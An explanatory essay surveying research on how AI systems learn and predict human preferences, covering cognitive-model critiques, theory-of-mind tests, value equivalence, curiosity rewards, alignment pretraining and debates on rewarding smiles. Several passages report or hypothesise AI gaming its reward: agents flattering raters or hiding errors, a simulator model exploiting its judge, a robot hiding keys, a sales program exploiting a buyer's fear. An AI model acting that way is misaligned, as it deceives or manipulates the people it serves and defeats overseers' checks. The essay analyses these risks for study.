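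Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* traces much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's responses that hold whatever the task is. For example, someone who has just pressed J five times will probably press it again. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four.

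The false instruction is not a very fair test, because the rest of the transcript showed people pressing other keys, so a sensible observer would conclude that they were ignoring the instruction. But when Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of keys pressed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It did best with the original instructions, so it does make some use of them.

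Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two options pays off more often, but the odds reverse halfway through. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch. When Centaur played the game, it never switched in some runs. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration when Centaur played another choice game by itself, but Namazova and colleagues did not find it in their own runs of that game. According to Science (2025), critics also pointed out that Centaur could recall more digits and respond faster than people can.

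*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step toward a model of behaviour without cognition. For predicting preferences, this objection matters most when someone faces a new kind of situation, where their past patterns are a poor guide. Another limitation is that people in many of Centaur's experiments are given a goal, often to win points, so the results show more about how people pursue a goal than about which goals they have.

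### Beliefs and motives

To predict what someone will do, a system usually needs to model what they believe as well as what they want. A child looks for biscuits in the cupboard because she wants one and thinks they are there, even if her brother has moved them. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to keep track of what others believe and want.

Early language models did well on classic stories about false beliefs, but those stories were probably in their training text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed small details of the stories in 2023, for example by making a mislabelled bag transparent so that the character could see what was inside. Models often failed to notice that the character would no longer be fooled. But later researchers found that many such errors came from a poor understanding of the physical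 world, such as not recognising that people can see through a transparent bag, rather than from an inability to represent beliefs.

Models did worse on harder tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that searches for deliberately confusing stories, on which GPT-4o and a version of Llama scored only slightly above chance. Training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so models could learn the task from suitable data. Both models are now old, but *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer ones, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds and still found some kinds much harder than others. Even a high score might not mean much in practice. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) distinguishes predicting what a character will do from adapting to a real partner, and most tests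 measure only prediction.

Recent models seem to have a consistent bias about motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. In some versions, the doctor reports the fraud. The models rated the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of two groups totaling 867 people.

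Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, gave the doctor who reported higher ratings for concern for others than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points. They also gave lower ratings for self-interest, by 0.10 to 1.46 points, and for wishing to harm the colleague, by 0.08 to 1.71. People's ratings aren't necessarily right, since the doctor is fictional and people may be too cynical. But a system meant to predict human judgements should predict any such cynicism too.

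Wu and Shi tested whether the models recognise the darker motives but have learned not to mention them. They examined the internal activity of Gemma 4, a smaller open model with the same bias. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each motive from the model's activity as it processed stories that stated the motive outright, then applied the classifiers to its activity just before it gave a rating. Activity associated with self-interest and malice was weak, in line with the low ratings, so the model didn't seem to be leaving out motives it had recognised. But its ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than its internal activity suggested.

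Gemma can represent malice, but it seldom attributes malice to a character unless the story supplies a reason. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people explained the employee's behaviour by a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of their answers, while Gemma did so in at most 1 percent. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55 to 93 percent of its answers.

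### Averages and individuals

Language models predict people's average preferences much better than individual ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 497 people ranked four AI models after talking to them, and a language model simulated the same people's rankings. The simulated and real scores for the four models correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the method. A high correlation is easier to get with only four models, and one of the two methods put the top two in the wrong order. For individuals, the simulation did better than chance but was less accurate than people were consistent with themselves.

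An average can also describe very few of the people it comes from. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares individual users' rankings of AI models with the overall ranking and finds an average correlation of 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each user's ranking rests on relatively few judgements, and the gap between the two figures suggests that the result depends heavily on the method. Even so, a system that always predicted the popular choice would often be wrong about individual users.

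Models might predict people's preferences better if they knew more about each person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and finances, and had it answer new questions as that person. They also asked the real people the new questions, in 19 studies with 164 measured outcomes. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale, and correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would give higher or lower answers than others.

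| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

All those answers made the model slightly better at telling people apart but hardly brought its own answers closer to theirs. Its answers also varied less from person to person than real people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results.

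*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI systems do poorly at predicting personal preferences. It tested 25 setups on more than 10,000 questions with definite answers. A GPT-6 model with its reasoning turned off got 81 percent right overall, but no setup got more than 54 percent right on questions about personal preferences. In a separate test, the best system correctly predicted 40 percent of people's answers to social surveys from demographic facts about them. Letting the models reason first added only about three points. Some of this failure is due to limited information, because nobody could work out a person's view of taxes from their age, job and religion alone. The survey test also left out the strongest models, so newer ones may do better.

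Models also predict some groups' answers less accurately than others'. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that models had the most trouble with religious and ideological groups. The best model tested, from early 2025, closed only about 40 percent of the gap between an even guess across the options and the real spread of answers. In Peng and colleagues' study, the model was more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views. Part of the reason may be that the training text contains little by or about some groups. Some groups' answers may also be easier to predict.

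### What people leave unwritten

Text is a poor record of preferences that people take for granted or would rather not admit. Hardly anyone writes that they like strangers to stand an arm's length away, although they notice when someone stands closer. Peng and colleagues found that correlations were lower on questions where one answer makes a person look good, and their simulated people seemed more inclined to give that answer. A model trained on what people say in public will tend to be least accurate where public and private preferences differ.

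Even a perfect prediction of what someone says they want might not capture what they would want after thinking it over. Suppose a man is about to accept a promotion that will keep him away from his children. A model might correctly predict that he will say yes and give money as the reason, but fail to predict that he would refuse if he spent a week imagining the next five years. The tests described above compare predictions with what people chose or said at the time, so a high score wouldn't show that a system could predict what people would want after reflection.

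Text contains some evidence about reflection. People write about regret, change their minds in the middle of an argument and advise others not to repeat their mistakes. A language model could learn from this that people who take such promotions often regret it. Predicting whether this particular man would regret it is harder, and models struggle to predict even what individuals say they prefer today.

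A model's errors can also look like wisdom. Peng and colleagues' simulated people were more rational, better informed and more trusting of others than the real ones. Their answers resembled the model's default answers more than the real people's, so they are at least as likely to reflect the model's own tendencies as what the real people would say on reflection.

Knowing why a person wants something would help predict whether they would still want it if the facts changed. So far, language models have been unreliable at supplying these reasons on people's behalf. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes an attempt to use people's reasons to predict what they would buy. People's own reasons worked best, and reasons invented by a language model often made the predictions worse. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a more modest approach, in which a model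 predicts a person's judgements from examples of their past judgements and, where available, their explanations.

### What an agent learns from reward

An agent that learns mainly from reward does not start from human writing. It needs to know only enough about the world to choose actions that bring reward. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) formalizes this for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment.

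Such an agent estimates how good an action is by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of what comes next. Ignoring any discount for delay, the estimate is

r + Σ p(s) × v(s)

where r is the immediate reward, p(s) is the probability that the action leads to situation s, and v(s) is the value of being in that situation. Researchers call this calculation a Bellman update. Two models of the world are value equivalent, for a given set of ways of acting and a given set of value functions, if they always produce the same updates.

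Imagine a robot that carries parcels down an office corridor. It earns 10 points for a quick delivery, or 6 if someone is in the way and it has to wait. When Anna leaves her desk, she goes to the window 30 percent of the time, to the noticeboard 50 percent of the time and to the coffee machine 20 percent of the time. Only the coffee machine is in the robot's way. If the robot sets off as Anna gets up, it can expect

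0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 points

Now suppose the robot has a false model in which Anna never visits the noticeboard and goes to the window 80 percent of the time. Under this model, the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6, which is also 9.2. The robot would make the same decisions with either model, so reward gives it no reason to correct the mistake, or to learn that Anna likes the light by the window and checks the noticeboard because she is looking for a flat.

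If the robot also earned points for bringing Anna's post to wherever she was going, it would have to tell whether that was the window or the noticeboard. Learning her motives might then help too. If she goes to the window for the light, she probably won't go there after dark, and a robot that knew this could predict her movements on its first winter evening. With more kinds of reward and more ways to act, fewer models are good enough. An agent that negotiates, sells or looks after patients would therefore need a much richer model of people than one that delivers parcels.

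Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity does better to use it on whatever affects value, and suggests that this helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games with a model it built itself. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models learned this way can ignore parts of the environment irrelevant to the task. But the principle describes what an agent needs, and an agent may learn more. It might have spare capacity, or its developers might also train it to predict everything it sees, in which case it could learn about the noticeboard anyway.

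For an agent trained only by reward, then, people matter only as far as they affect its reward. If a guard can switch the agent off, it has good reason to learn what makes her suspicious, but not that she misses her sister. If people rate its work, it has reason to learn what earns a high rating. Doing what they want often earns one, but flattery can too, and so can work with mistakes they won't notice.

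### Language models after reinforcement

A language model that is then trained heavily by reward should start with a broad model of human preferences learned from text. Reward training should improve the parts that raise its score, such as its model of what graders like. The rest may survive because training doesn't change it. But if training reuses the same connections for other things, that knowledge could fade, much as the mathematics did in models later trained only on general knowledge.

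Some evidence suggests that training a model to be a good assistant makes it worse at portraying people. Hu and colleagues found that this training made models better at predicting answers to questions on which most people agree, but worse at predicting answers to questions that divide people. The training made the models better at following the instruction to predict a group's answers, but it narrowed the range of answers they predicted.

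In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting with models with no assistant training. They trained these models on 21.4 million examples of human interaction, then used reinforcement learning on particular tasks. Their 8-billion-parameter model came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tests of simulating people, more than any one of the much larger leading models they compared it with. This suggests that general ability alone doesn't make a model good at simulating people. It doesn't show that the small model models people's preferences better than the larger ones, because the tests also cover style and role-play.

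When another language model in the same project judged how human the answers were and supplied the reward, the trained model learned tricks that raised its reward. The researchers had to build detectors to limit these tricks. As value equivalence would predict, the model had learned about whatever determined its reward, which was the judge rather than the people it was supposed to imitate.

It is less clear whether reinforcement erases knowledge about people or only stops a model from using it. Wu and Shi cite earlier findings that later training can leave a model's internal structure largely intact while weakening its effect on the model's output. Their own results for malice differ because the internal signal was weak too, but readings from a finished model can't show whether it was ever stronger. A little extra training on human choices should restore the knowledge quickly if it is still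 there, but relearning it should take much longer if it is gone. In that case, developers who want models to retain it would have to keep rewarding it or deliberately give the system a priority on people.

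## Could a built-in priority on people reliably produce models of their preferences?

Suppose a household robot in Anna's flat learns mostly from its own camera. Its designers want it to learn what she likes as well as where the chairs are. They could build in a priority on people in several ways.

The simplest design copies the way newborns turn their eyes toward people. Engineers train a small program to find people, freeze it, and let it turn a robot's camera toward anyone at the edge of the view. The robot then collects more footage of Anna and less of the chairs. Developers of a language model can do much the same by adding text in which people explain what they want to the training data, which determines what the model is exposed to.

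A second design leaves the camera alone and multiplies the robot's prediction errors about people, as acetylcholine may do in the brain. A third gives the robot extra reward whenever it gets better at predicting Anna, so it has a reason to follow her into the kitchen. A fourth copies the teaching signal by using a simple detector to label some things as agents, meaning things that act for themselves. The robot then learns what the labelled things have in common.

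### Curiosity about things that act

A learning bonus may not need a detector. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) deliberately left one out to see whether a curious program would still come to watch animate things. The program controlled a robot that could only turn or stay still in the middle of a simulated room. Each quarter of the room held one or two plain spheres, and the robot could see only one quarter's spheres at a time. Some spheres stayed put, rolled back and forth, or moved at random. Others behaved more like animals or people. One travelled from object to object, one chased another, one copied another's movements after a delay, and one hid behind a toy when the robot stared at it.

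The obvious way to make a program curious is to reward it for looking where its predictions are worst. But a sphere that moves at random stays unpredictable forever, so a program with this reward keeps staring at it. Kim and colleagues rewarded progress instead. Their program kept a running average of its own past versions and compared it with the current version:

reward = error of the averaged past model − error of the current model

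If the past and current models both have an error of 10 on the random sphere, looking at it gives no reward. A still sphere soon gives no reward either, because both errors fall to zero. But if the past model has an error of 10 on the chase and the current one has an error of 6, looking at the chase gives a reward of 4.

The researchers compared this reward with others in two rooms, each with one animate behaviour. The mixed room also had still, regular and random spheres, and the noisy room had three random spheres. Performance is the inverse of the final prediction error, divided by the same figure for a program that turned at random. The last column shows the number of animate behaviours, out of eight, for which the program became stuck on the random spheres in the noisy room.

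| What earned the reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Stuck on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over an average of past versions | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress over the version just before | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among several models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The program with the first reward also spent much more time watching the animate spheres than the other programs did. It often watched them in an early burst, then less as its predictions improved. In a pilot study, 12 adults who watched rolling robots showed a similar preference for the animate ones.

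However, Kim and colleagues gave the program a good deal of help. They supplied the spheres' positions rather than pictures, and specified which spheres' movements depended on one another. A version that had to predict all the spheres together did significantly worse.

The room also held little else worth learning. In a real flat, the robot could make progress in predicting the washing machine or the clouds outside, like Byrnes's cloud-watching machine. A detector could fix this if the robot earned its bonus only for progress on things the detector marked as people. The robot would then earn no bonus for clouds, and soon none for a photograph of Anna, because the photograph would become predictable. But the bonus would also stop once the robot could predict Anna's daily routine, which might happen long before it understood what she wanted.

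### Extra text about values

For language models, developers have mostly tried the design that adds training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. These made up about 1 percent of its training text. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant. The model without the added text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, and the model with it did so 9 percent of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40 and 6 percent.

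One percent was probably enough because the new documents kept repeating one lesson. Small models learned almost nothing from a far larger share of invented biographies, probably because each biography contained separate facts. Text about human wants would contain both kinds of information. A model might quickly learn that most people hate being woken at night, but it would need far more text to learn what night workers in a particular town want the council to do about it.

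Tice and colleagues changed what a model expects an AI to do, which is different from what it knows about people. As a last resort for changing a model's own values, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes another kind of selection, in which developers keep documents that are close to a chosen set of values and thin out those that reinforce unwanted ones. A preference model needs nearly the opposite, because it has to read about gamblers and bullies to predict what they want. Developers would therefore have to choose text for how much it reveals about people's wants, even when they disapprove of those wants.

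### Finding people in new places

A built-in priority on people depends on how accurately the detector recognises them. Engineers can build something much better than a detector for three dark blobs, and they can combine faces with voices, movement and signs that something is responding to the robot. But a detector that works well in Anna's flat may still mistake every mannequin in a clothes shop for a person.

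As with babies and chicks, how much harm such mistakes do depends on what the detector triggers. If it only turns the camera, the robot wastes some time on mannequins. If it controls a bonus, the robot may seek out mannequins for as long as it can learn something about them. If it supplies labels, the robot's model may wrongly predict that agents mostly stand still.

Failing to detect people may do more lasting harm. Suppose the detector often misses people in wheelchairs. The robot would collect less footage of them and learn less about what they want. Its designers might not notice the problem, because its predictions could still be good on average.

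In 2020, a reader asked Byrnes how well the brain's own steering works in unfamiliar conditions. The reader noted that some people abstain from sex or devote themselves to abstract moral theories such as utilitarianism, which hardly looks like successful steering by the lower brain regions. If the steering fails outside the conditions it evolved for, there is less reason to copy it. Byrnes called this a fair point but answered, cautiously, that the brain's methods could still give engineers tools and a starting point. More boldly, he suggested that copying them might produce an AI that cares about people for the same reasons that people do, and that engineers could then adjust it to be less jealous, for example. He added that this could fail because the system might need a human body to become sociable, or because even a wise and benevolent person might not stay that way with vastly more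 intelligence.

The reader's examples are about what people do rather than what they attend to. A monk who gives up sex can still know a great deal about people, and so can a utilitarian. The examples are therefore weak evidence that salience signals fail in new conditions, though Byrnes's reply doesn't show that the signals work there. The sea turtles that crawl toward hotels are better evidence of failure, because a simple cue leads them to the wrong thing.

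### From faces to wants

Even a perfect detector might lead the robot to learn the wrong things about people. Suppose the camera films Anna choosing between tea and coffee. If the robot has no idea which she will pick, it lacks one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. To predict exactly how her scarf will fold as she reaches for the cup, it might need thousands of bits. Giving everything about Anna a weight of 4 multiplies both errors by 4, so nearly all the extra learning would go into predicting the scarf. Some of the folds may also be as unpredictable as the random spheres.

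Designers could instead put the weight on predictions that depend on what Anna wants, such as which cup she will reach for and whether she will send it back. Kim and colleagues gave their program only the spheres' positions over time, which had a similar effect.

Labels can also help a learner get past appearances. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, trained networks on simple picture sequences modelled on experiments with infants. In one sequence, a girl goes to a cake rather than a bag, and then the cake and the bag change places. The network has to predict where she will go next. In these sequences, people and animals go to the same object as before, while things like suitcases go back to the same place.

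Two networks trained on 320 such sequences. One also received the word "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor, and it learned the task perfectly. The other got about 80 percent right, or 87 percent with four times as many sequences. In another version, the pictures also showed whether the actor had started to move by itself. A network that first learned to tell animate from inanimate actors by this cue then learned to predict their movements almost perfectly. A network that had to learn everything at once got 60 percent right with the smallest set of sequences and 85 percent with the largest.

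The labels were unusually helpful because they completely determined which rule applied in these sequences, whereas real people sometimes follow an object and sometimes go back to their usual chair. Still, nobody told the network what "animate" meant, so it had to learn what followed from the label. Treger and Ullman also tried labelling each actor with its goal, which also led to perfect scores. But a simple detector couldn't supply that label, since the goal is what the robot has to find out.

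Recognising an agent also doesn't guarantee understanding its goals. Treger and Ullman showed short films of the same kind to 200 people and to eight AI models that handle images and text. Of the people who saw an animate actor, 75 percent expected it to follow its object. The models nearly always identified correctly whether an actor was animate, but five of them predicted that it would follow its object only 35 to 53 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus predicted this 84 and 85 percent of the time, so a model can learn to make this prediction without a special priority on people. All eight models are older than today's best, and the newer model did better in three of the four families tested.

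### What choices leave open

A robot that watches the right things still has to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without assumptions about how people reason.

One of their examples is a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if his is even stronger. She can fold and give up the hand, or call, in which case the better hand wins the money. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, from the odds, that she has the better cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and thinks, from his confidence, that he has the better cards. With the right beliefs, wanting to win and wanting to lose can both explain her call.

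Armstrong and Mindermann put the general problem in a short formula:

π = p(R)

R is the reward, or what a person, say Alice, wants. The planner p is her way of turning wants into actions, including all her biases, and π is what she does in every possible situation. An observer can see at most π. For any R, some planner would turn it into exactly this behaviour. Alice might want nothing and follow a fixed set of habits. She might want, at each moment, to do exactly what she does. Or she might want the opposite and always choose the option she likes least. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because all three explanations fit everything she would ever do.

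Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The odd explanations do well on this measure because each needs only a description of Alice's behaviour and a short extra instruction. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that. Even if the sensible explanation were simple, reversing both the wants and the planner would produce another that is about as simple, in which Alice wants the opposite of what she really wants and reliably fails to get it.

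One critic replied that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that exactly this history happens. The critic added that a complicated account of Alice's wants might still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. This seems a good reply to the claim that the odd explanations are simpler, which Armstrong and Mindermann support mainly with informal arguments. It is weaker against the reversed explanation, which Armstrong stressed in response, because a program that looks for the lowest score is about as short as one that looks for the highest.

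Another reply is that the robot can predict people without separating their wants from their reasoning. It could learn that Alice calls in games like this without learning why. But the reason matters when circumstances change. If Alice sees that Bob's cards are weak, she should still call to win the money, but fold to let him win. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could learn what Alice wants by watching her in such a situation, but point out that we would already be making many assumptions, such as that she acts sensibly on what she sees.

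Some ambiguity remains even if the robot knows how a person plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of rewards that lead to the same choices. Suppose Anna crosses a bridge every morning on her way to a bakery. The bread might be worth 10 points to her and the bridge nothing. Or reaching the bridge could be worth 4 and the bread 6, while turning back at the bridge would lose her 4. She takes the same walk either way, but in the second case she would miss out on reaching the bridge if the robot fetched the bread for her.

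People can also misjudge their own experiences. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer who sees only a person's choices can't always detect this. Suppose Anna enjoys half her visits to one café and a fifth of her visits to another, but remembers half of her bad visits to each as good. She then believes she enjoyed 75 percent of her visits to the first and 60 percent of her visits to the second. Someone with an accurate memory who really did enjoy the cafés that often would make the same choices, so a robot that sees only where people go could never tell the two cases apart.

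Biechy and colleagues show that a robot could sometimes learn more by intervening. For example, it could arrange a long run of bad visits to one café. Someone who remembered the visits accurately would stop going, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, would probably keep going. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what a person already believes. Anna might also object to a robot deliberately spoiling her café visits to learn about her.

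Researchers can sometimes use examples instead of a theory of human error. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a program on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learned how behaviour reflects what someone wants. It came close to the highest possible score on an earlier test with imperfect planners and did well on simulated robot tasks. But researchers have to know the true rewards in the training examples, and the method works only if later behaviour is of the same kind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that people have finished learning how to get what they want.

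Human writing may supply many of the missing assumptions, because people often explain one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share some assumptions of this sort, since they often agree about what others want, and can't have learned them from observation alone. If so, to understand what her mother wants, a baby may also need something like Spelke's inborn system for social beings, in addition to a face detector and a good general learner. Engineers who copied only the detector would then leave out the part needed to infer what people want from footage of them.

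### Larger systems and competing goals

A built-in priority on people may make less difference as systems grow, because weighting some things more heavily matters less when a learner has plenty of data and capacity. This would be harmless if large systems learned what people want anyway, since the priority would then only save time. Giving a robot a bonus for learning about people is riskier, because a more capable robot can find more ways to earn it. For example, a robot rewarded for learning about Anna might hide her keys to see where she looks.

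Training for other goals can also undo the effect of a priority. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 invented documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers, though the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

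The extra text Tice and colleagues used had a more lasting effect. They trained their models further on more than two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. Afterwards, under a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, and the model with the extra text did so 9 percent of the time. One likely reason is that they used about a thousand times as much extra text as Brazilek and Tidmarsh. Timing seems to matter less, since adding the text only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit. Both experiments used models much smaller than today's best, so it is unclear how these effects change with size.

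Early training can also bias a system in ways nobody intended. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would. Those built on Llama favoured "agency", roughly getting things done, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", roughly getting along with others. The difference remained even when the developers used the same human ratings and training methods. So even if a system learns directly from people's judgements, its model of their preferences may depend partly on its earlier training text.

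Keeping the priority on people active throughout training would probably be safest. Babies have something like this, because they keep meeting people long after their newborn preference for face-like patterns has faded.

### Where a priority would matter most, and how to test it

A salience prior would matter most for a system that sees people but reads little about them, has limited capacity or experience, and is rewarded for something other than modeling them. Examples include a warehouse robot and the kind of brain-like AI that Byrnes studies, if it learned its whole model of the world from scratch. Language models need such a prior less because they learn so much about people from text, though extra data could still help them model groups that write little.

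To measure the effect, researchers could train robots in simulated homes whose inhabitants have programmed preferences. The inhabitants would sometimes hold false beliefs and make mistakes, so the robots couldn't simply infer preferences directly from actions. Because the researchers would know the true preferences, they could check the robots' predictions against them, which is impossible with real people.

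Some robots would have no built-in priority on people, and others would have a person detector that turned the camera, extra weight on errors about people, a learning bonus, or labels for agents. Another group would have an equally strong priority on pot plants, to test whether any benefit depended on the priority being on people. A further group would learn only from recordings made by the robots with the bonus. If this group learned as much about the inhabitants as those robots did, the bonus would have worked mainly by changing what the robots saw.

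The researchers should also vary the strength of the priority. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains three language models on opinions from two groups and raises one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in eleven steps. The robot experiment could use a similar range of strengths, with learners of several sizes and different amounts of competing work, such as cleaning.

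The tests should use new homes and new inhabitants, and require predictions that can't be made from faces and routines alone. Suppose Ben always takes the blue mug because he wrongly believes that the red one, his favourite, is cracked. Once he learns that it isn't, a robot that has learned only his routine will still predict that he takes the blue mug, while one that has learned what he wants and believes will predict that he switches to the red one.

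The researchers would then turn the priority off, train the robots on cleaning alone for a long time, and test them again. If larger robots without the priority eventually did just as well, the priority would mainly have saved training time. If they never caught up, or fell further behind as cleaning took up more of their training, the priority would be contributing something that size alone couldn't. A second study could compare the robots' predictions with what real volunteers chose after learning something new. This would show whether the robots had learned about people or only about the simple reasoning rules programmed into the simulated inhabitants.

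## Would a system that models human preferences also act on them?

A good con artist knows what people want. Suppose he befriends a widower and works out that the man misses his estranged son far more than he worries about money. He then phones the widower, pretending to be a friend of the son, and says the son is in trouble abroad and too ashamed to call. A kind neighbour who knew how much the widower missed his son might help the two make up. The same model of the widower is equally useful to the con artist and the neighbour.

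A short formula shows where they differ. A system that plans by predicting consequences picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ p(s | a) × u(s)

The probability that action a leads to outcome s is p(s | a), and u(s) is how much the system's goals favour that outcome. A model of human preferences makes p more accurate, because people's reactions are among the consequences of an action. It does not change u unless designers find a way to make the goals depend on the model.

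Suppose a program sells mattresses on commission. It earns 200 pounds on an expensive mattress and 60 on a cheap one, which would suit Ben better. Knowing nothing about Ben, the program estimates that recommending the expensive mattress has a 10 percent chance of making a sale and recommending the cheap one has a 50 percent chance. The expected commissions are 20 and 30 pounds, so it recommends the cheap one. Then it learns that Ben fears getting a bad back like his father's. Playing on this fear could raise the chance of the expensive sale to 40 percent, for an expected commission of 80 pounds. Ben is now worse off because the program knows him better. If it earned money only when he slept well, the same knowledge would help it explain why he should buy the cheap one.

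A well-meaning system needs a preference model too. A robot that fetched Anna's bread to save her the walk would not help her if the walk was the part she enjoyed. Language models still predict individual preferences rather poorly, which limits how well they can serve or manipulate a particular person.

### Rewarding smiles

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building human happiness into a machine's goals. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use these machines' output to reward more powerful machines when people were happy and penalise them when people were unhappy. The powerful machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and would value actions accordingly. The happiness recogniser resembles a salience detector,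 except that it sets the machine's goal as well as directing its attention.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the proposal in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He argued that a program trained to recognise smiling people might also accept a tiny picture of a smile. A superintelligent machine could make far more of these pictures than there could ever be people, so it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky compared this to a cautionary tale about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

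After reading a draft, Hibbard had already replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent machine, they could also build a recogniser better than any human at reading faces and voices. It would not be fooled by a picture that no person would mistake for a happy human being. He argued that Yudkowsky had no reason to assume engineers would build the recogniser so badly.

Hibbard was probably right about the smiley faces, but a recogniser that is very accurate on the inputs it usually gets can still fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. If the recogniser is wrong about one input in a million, a system that can choose the inputs may choose that one. Tinbergen's gull chicks, which liked a striped red rod, had much the same weakness.

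Even a perfect recogniser of happy faces wouldn't reliably detect happiness, because people can smile when they are drugged or frightened. Predicting their happiness years ahead wouldn't help if the machine could keep them drugged for years. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a superintelligent machine would know its makers hadn't meant this, but it would still act on the reward they had built.

### Does it help that language models understand values?

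In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of the alignment problem much easier. His essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discussed an example from Yudkowsky, in which someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building and the machine does so by blowing up the building. As Barnett understood the worry, nobody could write down a function that ranked outcomes the way people do, with all the exceptions they take for granted. But GPT-4 could already say that the person didn't want the explosion, and Barnett thought it judged everyday cases about as well as most people. He concluded that engineers had something close to the missing function and could use it to score a machine's plans.

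Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that they had always expected a superintelligent machine to understand what people value. They doubted whether anyone could make it care about those values, and being able to predict what people value does not give a machine the same goals.

Barnett had anticipated this answer. He agreed that understanding is different from caring, but said his point was that people now had a usable statement of human values that they could question and build on. This point seems right, though limited. Hibbard's engineers had to reward smiles because they had nothing better. Today's engineers can ask a language model whether a plan would leave people better off, and the model can take drugs and threats into account.

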